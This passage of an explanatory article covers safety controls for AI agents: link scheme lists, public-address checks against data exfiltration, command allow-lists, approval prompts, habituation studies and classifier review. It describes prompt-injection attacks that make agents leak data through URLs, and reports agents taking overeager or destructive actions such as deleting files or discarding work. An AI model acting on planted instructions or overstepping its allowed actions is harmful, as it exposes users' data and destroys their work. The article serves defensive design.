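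In its more recent documentation, Anthropic makes an exception for its desktop app, where links with a listed custom scheme do not open immediately. Being stricter there makes sense because a custom scheme is most likely to start another program on a computer with many installed apps. Anthropic also warns developers that a successful reply means only that Claude tried to open the link. An app that treats the reply as proof that the link opened could tell the user a page is open when the browser has blocked it.

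Under these rules, the user decides what happens to ordinary web links that are missing from the list, whereas Cockayne's check refuses an unlisted scheme outright. Asking the user makes sense for websites because there are far too many useful ones to list. But the window protects only users who read the address and recognise when it is wrong.

### What standards and frameworks require

The Model Context Protocol has strict rules for a similar situation, in which a connected service needs a password or a payment that should not pass through the agent. The service can ask the agent's software to send the user to a web page, a method that the protocol's *Elicitation* calls *URL mode*. The current specification (2026) forbids the software to open or preview the page without the user's explicit consent. The software must also show the full address and open the page so that the model can't read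 what the user types there.

The specification also recommends highlighting the domain and warning about suspicious addresses, such as those containing *Punycode*. Punycode encodes domain names with characters outside the basic Latin alphabet, some of which look almost identical to Latin letters. A product can skip these recommendations and still follow the standard. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to editors, has adopted much the same rules.

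The rules for URL mode do not list permitted schemes. They recommend that services use `https` except during development, and otherwise rely on the user's judgement. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) sets stricter rules for logging in. It requires login servers to use `https`, and after the login, the browser may return the user only to an `https` address or to a program on their own machine. A login uses a few predictable addresses, so they are easy to restrict. A developer could reasonably apply the same scheme check to URL mode, because a page for entering a password or paying does not need a `file` address.

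Many desktop apps are built with Electron, a framework based on web technology. Its function `shell.openExternal` passes a URL to the operating system, and developers should not use it with untrusted content, according to Electron's security guide. An agent's links often count as untrusted because the model may have copied the URL from a web page or made it up.

Electron's example code denies unexpected new windows and checks the address with a function called `isSafeForExternalOpen` before passing it to the operating system. Developers have to write that function themselves, so each app sets its own list of safe addresses. If a developer skips the check, the app will open any address.

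### Flaws from unchecked schemes

A well-known example is Notepad, the text editor that comes with Windows. It showed only plain text for decades, until Microsoft added support in 2025 for Markdown, a way of formatting text that includes clickable links. According to Help Net Security's *Windows Notepad Markdown feature opens door to RCE (CVE-2026-20841)*, Microsoft disclosed in February 2026 that clicking a malicious link in a Markdown file could make Notepad "launch unverified protocols that load and execute remote files".

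TechRadar's *Microsoft patches concerning Windows 11 Notepad security flaw* reported a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in that month's updates. The attack required someone to open the file and click the link. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20841*, the public record of the flaw, classifies it as command injection, in which a program fails to separate data from instructions.

The Notepad case is relevant to chat programs because they also turn Markdown into clickable links. Any reply can therefore include a link that starts another program, which developers may overlook if they think of links as formatting. The Model Context Protocol's security guide describes the same kind of flaw in agent software that opens a login address from a connected service without checking the scheme. Depending on how the software opens the address, this could run code inside the software or commands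 on the computer.

All of these warnings concern attackers. The case for using a scheme list to guard against model error rests mainly on what handlers can do, not on counts of accidents. The list probably prevents few mistakes, because a model that needs a web page will nearly always produce a web address. It also causes little inconvenience, because most users would rarely see a refusal.

### Why a list of trusted sites also falls short

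An allow-list of URL schemes checks only whether a link begins with a permitted scheme, such as `https`. It doesn't check which site the link leads to, what information the address contains or what the page will do. Since nearly all of an agent's links are web links, most of the risk remains.

Just opening a web address can disclose information. If a clinic's agent includes a patient's name when it searches for a drug, the name becomes part of the address, which the site may keep in its logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker could use planted instructions to cause such a disclosure. The user may notice nothing, because software often loads images and link previews in the background.

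*Silent Egress* (2026) tested automatic previews in a simulated setting and found that planted instructions caused an unintended network request about 89% of the time. In 95% of the successful attacks, checks that looked only at the agent's answer found nothing wrong. The experiment tested attacks, so the percentages don't apply to honest mistakes. But a mistaken disclosure would be equally hard to find in the answer, because the clinic's agent would still report the correct dose.

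*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, recounts that the blog's author reported the problem to OpenAI in early 2023 but found little interest in a fix. He also reported it to Microsoft, which in May 2023 restricted the images that its Bing chatbot could load.

OpenAI gives two reasons why letting an agent open only well-known sites isn't enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link that begins at a trusted site may end at an unknown one. People also use far more sites than any list could hold, so a strict list would produce frequent false alarms. Users who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

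An agent can also make an honest mistake and send a trusted site information that the site should not have. The clinic's agent might include the patient's name in a search on a reputable medical site, which has no more right to the name than an obscure site does.

### OpenAI's check for public addresses

OpenAI checks whether the exact address is already public. A separate program, called a crawler, explores the web as a search engine does and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it has already recorded is much less likely to contain the user's private data.

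When ChatGPT is about to load an address automatically, the software looks for it in this index. If it finds an exact match, the agent can load the page or image. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that OpenAI hasn't verified the link and that it may share information from the conversation. A user who sees the warning can still open the link.

In the clinic example, the index would probably include the ordinary page about the drug. It would not include a search address containing the patient's name, so the agent could not load that address without a warning. This would be true whether an attack or a careless search put the name there. The check might also catch some addresses the model invented, since an address with no page is unlikely to be in an index of real pages.

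The check can also raise false alarms. A page published an hour ago may not be in the index yet, and a document shared by private link should never be in it. Search results are also a problem because each new search creates a new address. OpenAI doesn't report in its article how often harmless links trigger the warning. If they trigger it often, users may learn to ignore the warning, as OpenAI feared they would with a list of trusted sites.

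OpenAI promises only that the agent will not quietly leak a user's data through the address, not that the page is accurate or free of harmful instructions. Its check also doesn't control what the agent does after a page loads, so the agent could still fill in a form on a public page with the wrong person's details. If an agent opened last year's price list instead of this year's, the address would pass both the scheme check and OpenAI's, because both lists are public pages with `https` addresses.

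## Allow-lists of terminal commands

An allow-list of terminal commands works like a list of permitted URL schemes, but its entries are much harder to judge. A `mailto` link opens the mail program, whereas a `git` command may display a project's history or discard a day's work.

### How the software matches a command

Suppose a user has allowed `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests, and the agent proposes `npm test && git push`. The `&&` makes the shell run the second command if the first succeeds. If the software checked only the start of the line, the agent could also upload the code without asking. Anthropic's Claude Code therefore splits the line at `&&` and six other separators, and runs it without asking only if every part is allowed.

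Claude Code also ignores certain prefixes that don't change what a command does. For example, a rule for `npm test` also applies to `timeout 30 npm test`, which runs the same tests but stops them after 30 seconds.

The strictest rules match only exact text. In Claude Code, `Bash(npm test)` permits `npm test` and no variation of it. OpenAI's *Rules* explains that Codex matches prefixes instead, comparing the first few words of a command with the rule. A rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub, covers `gh pr view 7888` but not `gh pr --repo openai/codex view 7888`, where an option comes before `view`.

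Rules can also contain patterns. In Claude Code, `*` stands for any text. Warp, a terminal program with a built-in agent, uses regular expressions, a more elaborate notation for describing text.

A pattern can easily match more commands than its author intended. Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, an older version of the Claude Code guide, included `Bash(git * main)` in a sample allow-list. The rule matches `git log --oneline main`, which only displays the main branch's history, but it also matches `git merge main`, which changes the user's own branch. Claude Code now shows a warning at startup if an allow rule has a `*` in that position.

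After the comparison, the software runs the command, refuses it or asks the user. If several rules match, the strictest one applies. In Claude Code, this is true even if the more lenient rule is more specific, so a user who denies `aws *` can't make an exception by allowing `aws s3 ls`.

Some lines are too complicated to split reliably. Codex splits only simple chains of plain words. If the line contains a loop, a variable or a wildcard, Codex treats the whole line as one command, so a rule that allows `git add` no longer matches. Claude Code asks for approval when it can't fully parse a command or when the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

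### Warp's lists

Warp's *Profiles & Permissions* describes an allow-list that is empty by default and a deny-list that already contains patterns for `rm`, `curl`, `wget` and `eval`, among others. The agent has to ask before running a command on the deny-list. The deny-list overrides both the allow-list and the "Always allow" setting for command execution.

An agent with an empty allow-list may still run some commands without asking for approval. By default, the command-line version of Warp lets the agent run a command when it is confident and ask when it is uncertain. This does little to prevent mistakes, since an agent that has misjudged a path may still be confident.

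Users of the command-line version can also weaken the deny-list by accident, because any list they write in the settings file replaces the built-in one. Someone who adds a single entry for a deployment command therefore loses the protection against `rm` unless they copy the original entries too. Warp warns about this in its documentation.

In "Run until completion" mode, the agent finishes the task without asking. Warp's earlier *Agent Permissions* page described this mode as ignoring the deny-list entirely. The mode still ignores the list by default, but users can now keep it in force, and rules set by a team's administrator always apply.

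### Codex's rules

Codex's rules control which commands it may run outside its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex by default runs commands in the project folder automatically, without network access. It asks the user before running a command that needs the network or changes files elsewhere. A rule can override this default for commands with a given prefix. `allow` runs the command outside the sandbox without asking, `prompt` asks each time, and `forbidden` blocks it.

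A rule can include examples of commands that it should and shouldn't match. Codex tests these when it loads the rules, which could reveal a mistake like the misplaced option in the GitHub example. A rule can also include a reason, which Codex may show to the user with an approval prompt or a refusal.

If a rule has no decision, however, Codex treats it as `allow`. Someone who meant to block a command but forgot that line would let Codex run it outside the sandbox. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would favour the opposite choice. OpenAI describes the rules as experimental, so this could change.

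A user who wants more control can set Codex's approval setting to `untrusted`. Codex then automatically runs only read operations known to be safe, and needs the user's approval for commands that can change something, such as destructive Git operations.

### Cursor's run modes

As of October 2026, Cursor's *Run Modes* describes three modes. In *Allowlist*, listed commands run without approval, and the user can choose to let other commands run in a sandbox. In *Auto-review*, listed commands also run immediately. Other commands run in the sandbox if they can, and a classifier reviews the rest. *Run Everything* has no checks of this kind.

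Cursor stopped offering new users a fourth mode, *Ask Every Time*, in May 2026. It tells anyone who wants that behaviour to choose Allowlist and leave the list empty. A week later it made Auto-review the recommended default.

Cursor's *Agent Security* calls the run modes "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary". That description covers the allow-list as well as the classifier. Cursor considers the list more predictable than the classifier, and its forum announcement *Auto-review Run Mode* advises people who want strict control to use Allowlist and approve the remaining calls themselves.

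According to a reply in the forum thread *Bug*, an allow-list entered in the editor's settings works together with Auto-review, but the same list in `permissions.json`, a configuration file, turns Auto-review off and leaves the user in Allowlist mode.

| Question | Warp | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does an allowed command skip? | The approval prompt | The approval prompt and the sandbox | The approval prompt, the classifier and the sandbox |
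| What happens to an unlisted command? | By default in the command-line version, the agent decides whether to ask | It runs in the sandbox, and Codex asks if it needs more access | In Auto-review, it runs in the sandbox or goes to the classifier |
| What can override an allow rule? | The deny-list | A stricter rule | Separate protections, such as one against deleting files |

In Codex and Cursor, adding a command to the list therefore removes the sandbox as well as the approval prompt. Cursor's *Terminal*, an older page, says that listed commands "skip sandbox restrictions and run immediately". A user who adds a command only to avoid the prompt may not realise that it will also run with wider access.

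### What a command's effect depends on

The name of a terminal command doesn't limit its effect in the way a URL scheme limits what a link can open. A list of URL schemes can be as short as Cockayne's three entries, and each scheme leads to one kind of program. An `https` link won't start the calculator, though the rest of the address still matters.

Arguments can make an otherwise harmless command destructive, as `-delete` does with `find`. A command's effect also depends on the current folder. `rm -r build` deletes a folder called `build`, which in a software project usually holds files that the computer can quickly regenerate. One level up, a folder with the same name might hold an architect's only copy of a set of drawings. A rule that matches only the command's text can't distinguish the two cases.

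Many commands also start other programs. `npm test` runs whatever the project's `package.json` file defines as its test, which could be a spelling check in one project and a script that fills and empties a database in another. To know what an allow-list entry for `npm test` permits, the person who wrote it would have to read the scripts of every project where the agent might use it, and again after each change.

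### Six everyday commands

Suppose a developer building an online shop has worked since morning without committing anything to Git. To avoid constant requests for permission, they allow six kinds of command. The table uses Claude Code's notation, where `*` stands for any text, but does not account for any checks the software itself might add.

| Rule | Normal use | An honest mistake it permits | Narrower rule |
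|---|---|---|---|
| `ls *` | List files | None that loses work | No change |
| `grep *` | Search inside files | None that loses work | No change |
| `find *` | Find files by name or date | `find . -delete -name "*.log"` deletes everything in the folder | `find` without options that delete, write or run programs |
| `git *` | Manage versions of the project | `git checkout -- .` discards the day's changes to existing files | `git status`, `git log *` and `git diff *` |
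| `cp *` | Copy files | `cp config.example.js config.js` replaces the shop's settings with sample ones | `cp -n *`, which doesn't overwrite existing files |
| `npm run *` | Run the project's scripts | `npm run reset` empties a database when the agent meant to restart the server | `npm test` |

Four of the six could destroy work, although `rm` isn't on the list. A deny rule for `rm` wouldn't stop any of these mistakes.

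In the `find` example, the agent tries to delete log files but puts the options in the wrong order. `find` processes them from left to right, so it deletes each file before checking its name. It would also delete the `.git` folder, where Git keeps the project's earlier versions, so the developer could recover the shop only from a copy stored elsewhere.

In the Git example, the agent breaks `cart.js` and tries to undo its edit, but it gives Git the wrong path. It passes a dot, which stands for the whole current folder, instead of naming the file. Even naming only `cart.js` would have discarded anything the developer had changed in that file that morning.

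Each narrower rule adds approval requests or still lets the agent make unwanted file changes. If only three Git commands are allowed, the agent has to ask before it commits. `git log` and `git diff` can also write their output to a file, so they aren't completely read-only. Codex's `untrusted` setting requires approval for Git options of this kind. `cp -n` protects existing files, but the agent can still leave copies in the wrong folder. Even `ls` is harmless only if the software also checks where the output goes, because `ls > notes.txt` replaces the contents of `notes.txt`. Claude Code checks that destination as if the agent were editing the file directly.

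It is difficult to restrict `find` with a simple prefix rule, because `-delete` can appear anywhere after the first word. Claude Code has a built-in check that asks the user before running `find` with `-delete`. To skip the prompt, the user has to allow a complete command, such as `find build -type f -delete`, which only permits deleting files in the `build` folder.

Warp, by contrast, gives `find .*` as an example of a read-only command that people often add to the allow-list. Warp automatically runs any command that matches the list, even if it isn't read-only. The rule would therefore allow the mistaken deletion unless a deny-list entry blocked it, and the entry for `rm` would not.

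Developers can also restrict commands by location. In `acceptEdits` mode, Anthropic's Claude Code can run `rm`, `mv`, `cp` and a few other file commands without asking, but only on files inside the working folder. This protects the rest of the disk, but it would not protect the shop's settings, because `config.js` is in the working folder.

### Interpreters and project scripts

A rule like `python *` is broader than these six rules, which each name a particular tool, because Python is an *interpreter*, a program that runs whatever code it receives. The agent can write a script that renames photos, deletes them or uploads them, and in each case the command may be just `python script.py`. The rule allows all three, even though its author knows nothing about the code.

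Programs that prepare a working environment and then run another command in it raise the same problem. A rule for `devbox run *` covers any command that comes after `run`, including one that deletes the whole folder. Anthropic advises users to write a separate rule, such as `devbox run npm test`, for each inner command.

The rule `npm run *` allows only scripts defined in the project, but scripts can be added after the user writes the rule, and the agent may have written some of them itself. If the agent makes a mistake in a new cleanup script, the existing rule lets the script run for the first time without the user's approval.

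Claude Code suspends broad allow-list rules when it enters auto mode, because a rule such as `python *` would exempt every Python script from the classifier's review. The suspended rules are those that allow the whole shell, interpreters, package managers' `run` commands or starting further agents. Claude Code restores them when the user leaves auto mode.

Narrow rules such as `npm test` stay in force, even though a project's tests can in principle do anything. Dropping these rules too would send a very common command to the classifier every time it runs. But the agent may have just edited the tests, so the rule also exempts any mistake it made in them from the classifier's check.

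Anthropic had warned that its list of broad rules would be incomplete, and it later had to extend the list. Until version 2.1.236, Claude Code kept rules for Monitor, another tool that runs shell commands. If a rule allowed every use of Monitor, those commands ran without review.

The published list doesn't mention `git *`, which is also broad. By default, the classifier treats `git checkout -- .` as discarding unsaved work and blocks it. If the developer's `git *` rule remains, the command may run before the classifier checks it, so it makes sense to replace that rule with narrower ones before using auto mode.

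### The case for lists

Vendors and researchers have repeatedly found that a list that matches the text of commands misses some it was meant to cover. Anthropic calls rules that try to restrict a command's arguments "fragile". In one of its examples, a rule that allows downloads from `http://github.com/` doesn't match the same address with `https`.

As with URL schemes, this kind of gap is usually a nuisance in an allow-list but can be dangerous in a deny-list. A more serious problem with an allow-list is that a rule may match as intended and still permit something its author didn't foresee, as `git *` did in the shop.

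Allow-lists work best for narrow commands that only read. For example, a rule for exactly `git status` permits only that command, which lists changed files. OpenAI's own rules for viewing code changes and inspecting servers are also of this kind. Warp gives a slightly broader example that allows the `build`, `check` and `test` subcommands of `cargo`, the build tool for the programming language Rust. These subcommands aren't read-only, since they can run the project's own code, but the rule excludes the subcommand that publishes a package.

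A team can also keep its allow-list with the project's code, where colleagues can read it and ask why someone allowed a certain command. It is much harder to find out in advance what a classifier will allow. A classifier may allow a command one day and block it another, whereas a list's results stay the same until someone edits it.

Checking a command against an allow-list of twenty rules takes almost no computation and no noticeable time. A classifier has to read part of the conversation and the proposed action each time, which delays the command and, on some of Anthropic's plans, adds to the user's bill.

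Allow-lists also reduce how often the agent asks the user for approval. If an agent proposes 40 commands in an hour and 30 of them are `git status`, `git diff` or `npm test`, three rules cut the number of questions from 40 to 10. The remaining ten are more likely to need the user's attention. Claude Code automatically recognises a fixed set of read-only commands, including `ls`, `cat` and `grep`, so users don't have to write rules for these.

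An allow-list that starts out narrow can become broad, because it is easiest to add a rule in the middle of a task. When Claude Code asks for permission to run `npm test`, it also offers not to ask again for `npm test *`. Accepting saves a permanent rule for the whole project that is broader than the command on the screen. Codex may also suggest a prefix, which OpenAI advises users to review carefully before accepting. Cursor's older documentation describes an "Add to allowlist" button that appears after the sandbox has stopped a command. A user who clicks it to get the command working also exempts that command from the sandbox in future.

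Each of these rules stays in effect after the task it was added for. In Claude Code, the `/permissions` command lists every saved rule and the file it comes from, so the developer could find `git *` and delete it.

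## Warnings, banners and approval prompts

With an allow-list, a person still has to approve some commands, and with an opt-in switch, someone has to decide whether to turn an ability on. Both decisions depend on what the software shows the person at the time. A warning can appear once when someone enables an ability, stay on the screen while the ability is on, or appear before a single action.

| When the warning appears | What the user can decide | What the user may not know |
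|---|---|---|
| When someone enables the ability | Whether they need it, and how widely to allow it | Which actions the agent will choose later |
| While the ability is on | Whether to watch, stop the agent or turn the ability off | Whether the next action is a mistake |
| Before an action | Whether to allow this command, link or app | What the action will change |

### OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels

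When OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode in February 2026, it also introduced an "Elevated Risk" label for a short list of existing features in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and Codex. The company was concerned that some network-connected features carry risks the industry's safeguards don't yet fully address.

One of these features is Codex's internet access, which a developer might turn on to let the agent look up documentation. Next to the label, the settings screen explains what will change, what risks the access may introduce and when it is appropriate. The same screen lets the developer limit the agent to certain websites. This is a good place for a warning because the developer can respond by choosing a safer setting without giving up the feature.

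OpenAI introduced the labels to protect against prompt injection. A user who reads about planted instructions may still not expect an agent to upload the wrong file by mistake.

OpenAI plans to remove a label once it decides that better security has reduced the risk enough for general use. Removing old labels keeps the remaining ones useful, since labels on every feature would not help people choose between them. OpenAI makes this decision itself, and its announcement includes no measurable threshold.

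A warning shown when someone switches on an ability has the advantage of appearing rarely and while the person is making a decision. But they may have forgotten it by the time the agent does something risky. On a shared computer, people other than the administrator may never have seen it.

### Notices that an agent is in control

A *persistent banner* stays visible while a risky ability is on. Phones similarly show a small coloured dot while an app is using the microphone. A user who notices the dot can decide whether the app should be using the microphone and close it if not.

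A banner can remind users that an agent still has control of the screen after the task that needed it. This can help them decide whether to open a private document or leave the computer, but it can't help them judge the agent's next click.

Claude's notice for computer use on a Mac is briefer. According to Anthropic's guide for the command line, a notification reading "Claude is using your computer · press Esc to stop" appears the first time Claude uses the computer in response to each message. A second notification appears when Claude has finished.

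A macOS notification normally disappears after a few seconds, so someone who returns to their desk halfway through a long task may not see it. They would still have other clues, such as the hidden apps and the progress shown in the terminal window. Between tasks, the setting stays on but these clues are gone.

The Esc key works from anywhere on the computer, so the user doesn't need to find a menu while the pointer is moving. Pressing it can't undo clicks Claude has already made.

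### Claude's warnings about powerful apps

When Claude asks to use an app, the prompt also lists any extra permissions it wants, such as access to the clipboard, and the number of other apps it will hide. For three groups of apps, Anthropic adds a specific warning:

| Warning | Apps |
|---|---|
| "Equivalent to shell access" | Terminals and code editors, such as Terminal and VS Code |
| "Can read or write any file" | Finder, the Mac's file manager |
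| "Can change system settings" | System Settings |

These warnings are more useful than a general statement that computer use is risky, because each describes what the user would be allowing. Someone who wants Claude to move one photo can see that approving Finder allows much more. "Equivalent to shell access" is less helpful to someone who has never used a shell, although developers are the main users of the command-line version. The phrase also overstates Claude's access, since Claude can't type in those apps.

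The user decides whether to allow access to Finder before knowing which files Claude will select, so the prompt helps the user decide about the app but not about a particular deletion.

### Apple's warning about pasted commands

Apple's *Terminal and script protections* describes a warning for people who might paste a harmful command into Terminal because a website or a message told them to. Since macOS 26.4, a dialog can explain the risk and ask for confirmation before the pasted text runs. It appears whatever the text contains, but only under three conditions:

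- The user has not opened Terminal for more than 30 days.
- The Mac has no common developer tools installed.
- The text comes from certain apps, such as a web browser, Mail or Messages.

Apple also suppresses the dialog for 24 hours after someone first sets up the Mac.

Apple shows its warning about pasting commands into Terminal only to people who rarely use Terminal, because a developer who pastes commands all day would soon click through it without reading. Occasional users may read the warning, and they are also less likely to know what the command does. An agent's maker could similarly warn a user the first time the agent deletes something outside the project, but not every time it runs a test.

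Apple designed the dialog to protect people from attackers, but it could also let someone reconsider a mistaken command copied from a chatbot in the browser. It applies to text that a person pastes, so it would not appear when an agent runs the same command through its own shell tool.

### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

An approval prompt comes at the most useful moment, after the agent has chosen an action but before it carries it out. But the user often sees only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of incidents with agents and files, found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action (the two groups overlap slightly).

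The analysis gives `python3 setup.py` as an example. The command looks routine, but a user would have to open the script to know what they were allowing.

Incident reports don't include the mistakes that a prompt prevented, so these numbers can't measure how often approval works. But they do show that some users never see a prompt because they have turned prompts off, and that others read the prompt but can't tell what will happen.

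### Do people heed warnings?

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013), the largest study of warnings in ordinary use, found that many people heed them. It examined more than 25 million warnings, using data reported by the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Threatpost dates the data to May and June 2013. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the site.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
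|---|---|---|
| The site may contain harmful software or imitate another site | About 10% | About 25% |
| The browser can't verify the site's encrypted connection | 33% | 70% |

Firefox and Chrome users clicked through the same kind of warning at very different rates, so it makes little sense to say that people generally ignore warnings. However, the study was not an experiment, and the two groups of users may have differed in other ways. Akhawe and Felt also found that users were most likely to click through warnings about the most common type of connection error, and they interpreted this as a sign of fatigue.

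A browser shows a malware warning when a particular site looks dangerous, and the user can usually go elsewhere. An agent mostly asks for approval because a command belongs to a category that requires it, and refusing may stop the user's task. The low click-through rates for malware warnings are therefore the best result to expect from agents' approval prompts.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) studied habituation, the decline in a person's response to a repeated stimulus. Its first experiment used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to repeated warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight, so it declined over the week.

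Their second experiment measured behaviour. Each weekday for three weeks, students chose, installed and ranked three Android apps on their own phones, using an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell their browsing data, and the students had to pass a quiz on these rules before they started.

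Of the 102 students in the analysis, 55 always saw a warning with the same design. The other 47 saw designs that varied, for example in colour or animation. At the start, both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the rate had fallen to 55% with the unchanging design and 76% with the varying one.

The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, or about 70 over the three weeks. A coding agent can produce that many approval prompts in an afternoon. In both groups, the list of permissions changed from app to app, but in the first group the warning always looked the same. Users may therefore stop paying attention to an approval prompt that always looks the same, even if it shows a different command each time.

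### What carries over to a banner that never changes

Vance and colleagues tested dialogs that people had to answer, so the fall from 87% to 55% doesn't predict how many people would overlook a persistent banner. A banner needs no answer, so there is no risky app to reject and no equivalent way to count failures.

The decline in attention probably carries over to banners, because it results from seeing the same thing repeatedly. A banner that stays on the screen all day is an extreme case. Users may even stop noticing it sooner than they would a dialog, since they never have to click it away.

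The recovery between days suggests that this would slow down if the banner appeared only while the ability was on, and the ability turned itself off after each task. The user would get a rest from the banner, and its return would be noticeable. If someone leaves screen control on for months, they stop noticing the banner. Changing its colour or shape from time to time might help, as it did for the dialogs, but a banner that keeps moving would also distract people from their work.

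Unlike a dialog that has closed, a banner can still help someone who has stopped noticing it. If the pointer moves unexpectedly, they know to check the banner to see whether an agent is responsible and how to stop it.

### People supervising agents

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested approval prompts on 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, a trip to the airport and follow-up tasks. The day's goals required 11 of the actions. The other seven, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet or reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond those goals.

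One group approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| How the group decided | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
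|---|---|---|---|
| The user answered every request | 34 | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model referred some requests to the user | 44 | 10 | 53.9% |
| The user wrote rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Even the first group allowed 96 of its 238 overreaching actions, although each prompt described the action in plain language. The group was somewhat selective, as 30 of the 34 people allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, but only 12 allowed the permanent deletion.

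Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't lead people to block more of the overreaching actions. The session may have been too short for fatigue to matter, since people spent only about two minutes on their decisions.

Writing rules made things worse, mainly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they were asked about. It is unclear why they approved more than the other groups did. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel that the assistant was already under control.

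Nothing in the simulation could harm the participants, which may have made them more lenient than they would be with their own files. Some may also have wanted the help, so not every approval was a mistake. But more than a third of the 18 actions went too far, and people watching a real agent would probably see far fewer such requests and be less alert to them.

Professional developers also vary in how carefully they read permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents in software work and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that careful review defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds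 I have to click something".

However, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee recalled an agent that asked to delete the C drive, even though it was working in a confined environment, and the prompt gave a person the chance to stop the deletion.

The participants described their own habits and may overestimate how carefully they read. Salerno and colleagues recruited them partly through professional contacts and online forums, so they aren't a representative sample of developers. Still, the answers suggest that many people save their attention for requests that look dangerous, which would be sensible unless some dangerous requests look harmless.

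### What a 93% approval rate shows

The 93% approval rate mentioned earlier is Anthropic's figure for Claude Code, reported in early 2026. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the rate at 97%. Neither figure alone shows that people approve requests without looking at them.

An approval rate alone doesn't show how many harmful requests users catch. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them harmful, and users approve 93%. The 70 requests they refuse might include all five harmful ones or none of them.

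If five of 1,000 requests were harmful, a reviewer who refused only those five would approve 99.5%. A high approval rate would prove that people missed a harmful request only if they refused fewer requests than were harmful. At a 97% approval rate, they would have refused 30 requests, which could include all five harmful ones.

Before it changed the default, Anthropic tested how often people stop commands known to be dangerous. According to Hyrax, a website that reported on the change, the testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If these rates held for the example above, a person would catch fewer than one of the five harmful requests on average.

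This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 93% figure, and the decline resembles what Vance and colleagues found. But Anthropic has an interest in the result because it offers auto mode as the alternative. People may also be less careful in a test than when their own work is at risk.

Hyrax also reported that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes before it starts work, and inferred that users read plans carefully but approve individual actions by reflex. That may be right, but plans may also need changes more often than individual actions do, in which case the rejection rates would differ even if people read both with the same care.

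### A model that reviews actions

If people can't review hundreds of requests attentively, a second model can review them instead, like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic withholds from the classifier the files and web pages the agent has read. It also removes the agent's own explanations, because they might lead the classifier to judge a dangerous action safe.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with an instruction to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons through the same information before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage rarely runs.

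Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work as well as on the 52 overeager actions mentioned earlier.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cuts the number of wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to about 40, but it also allows some actions that the first stage had rightly blocked. Anthropic accepted this because a tool that blocked one ordinary action in twelve would be hard to work with. When the classifier wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way to continue the task.

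The 17% is about nine of 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so it leaves out any overeager actions that nobody noticed.

If the same rates held for the 1,000 requests in the earlier example, the classifier would block about four of the five harmful ones and about four of the 995 harmless ones. It would refuse about eight requests in all, while the users would refuse 70.

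In its original article, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviews every action. It also advised against replacing careful human review of critical systems with auto mode. By August, however, Anthropic wrote that auto mode had "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. In the test Hyrax reported, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did not get worse as sessions went on. Anthropic's two statements can both be true if few people keep reviewing carefully for long.

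Anthropic introduced auto mode in March as a research preview and made it generally available in July, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Mboizi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* that it became the default for Pro, Max and Team users on 14 August. Organisations on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in to it. Pro, Max and Team users who want to approve each action by hand now have to choose that setting.

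OpenAI offers a similar option for Codex called *Auto-review*, in which a separate agent answers the requests that Codex would otherwise send to the user when it needs to go beyond its sandbox. The reviewer can't widen the sandbox's general limits, and if it refuses a request, Codex has to find a safer way or ask the user.

In a summary of its internal results, OpenAI wrote that sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approved around 99% of the requests it received. Human users of Claude Code approved 93%. Neither rate proves that requests were reviewed carelessly.

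### Independent tests of auto mode

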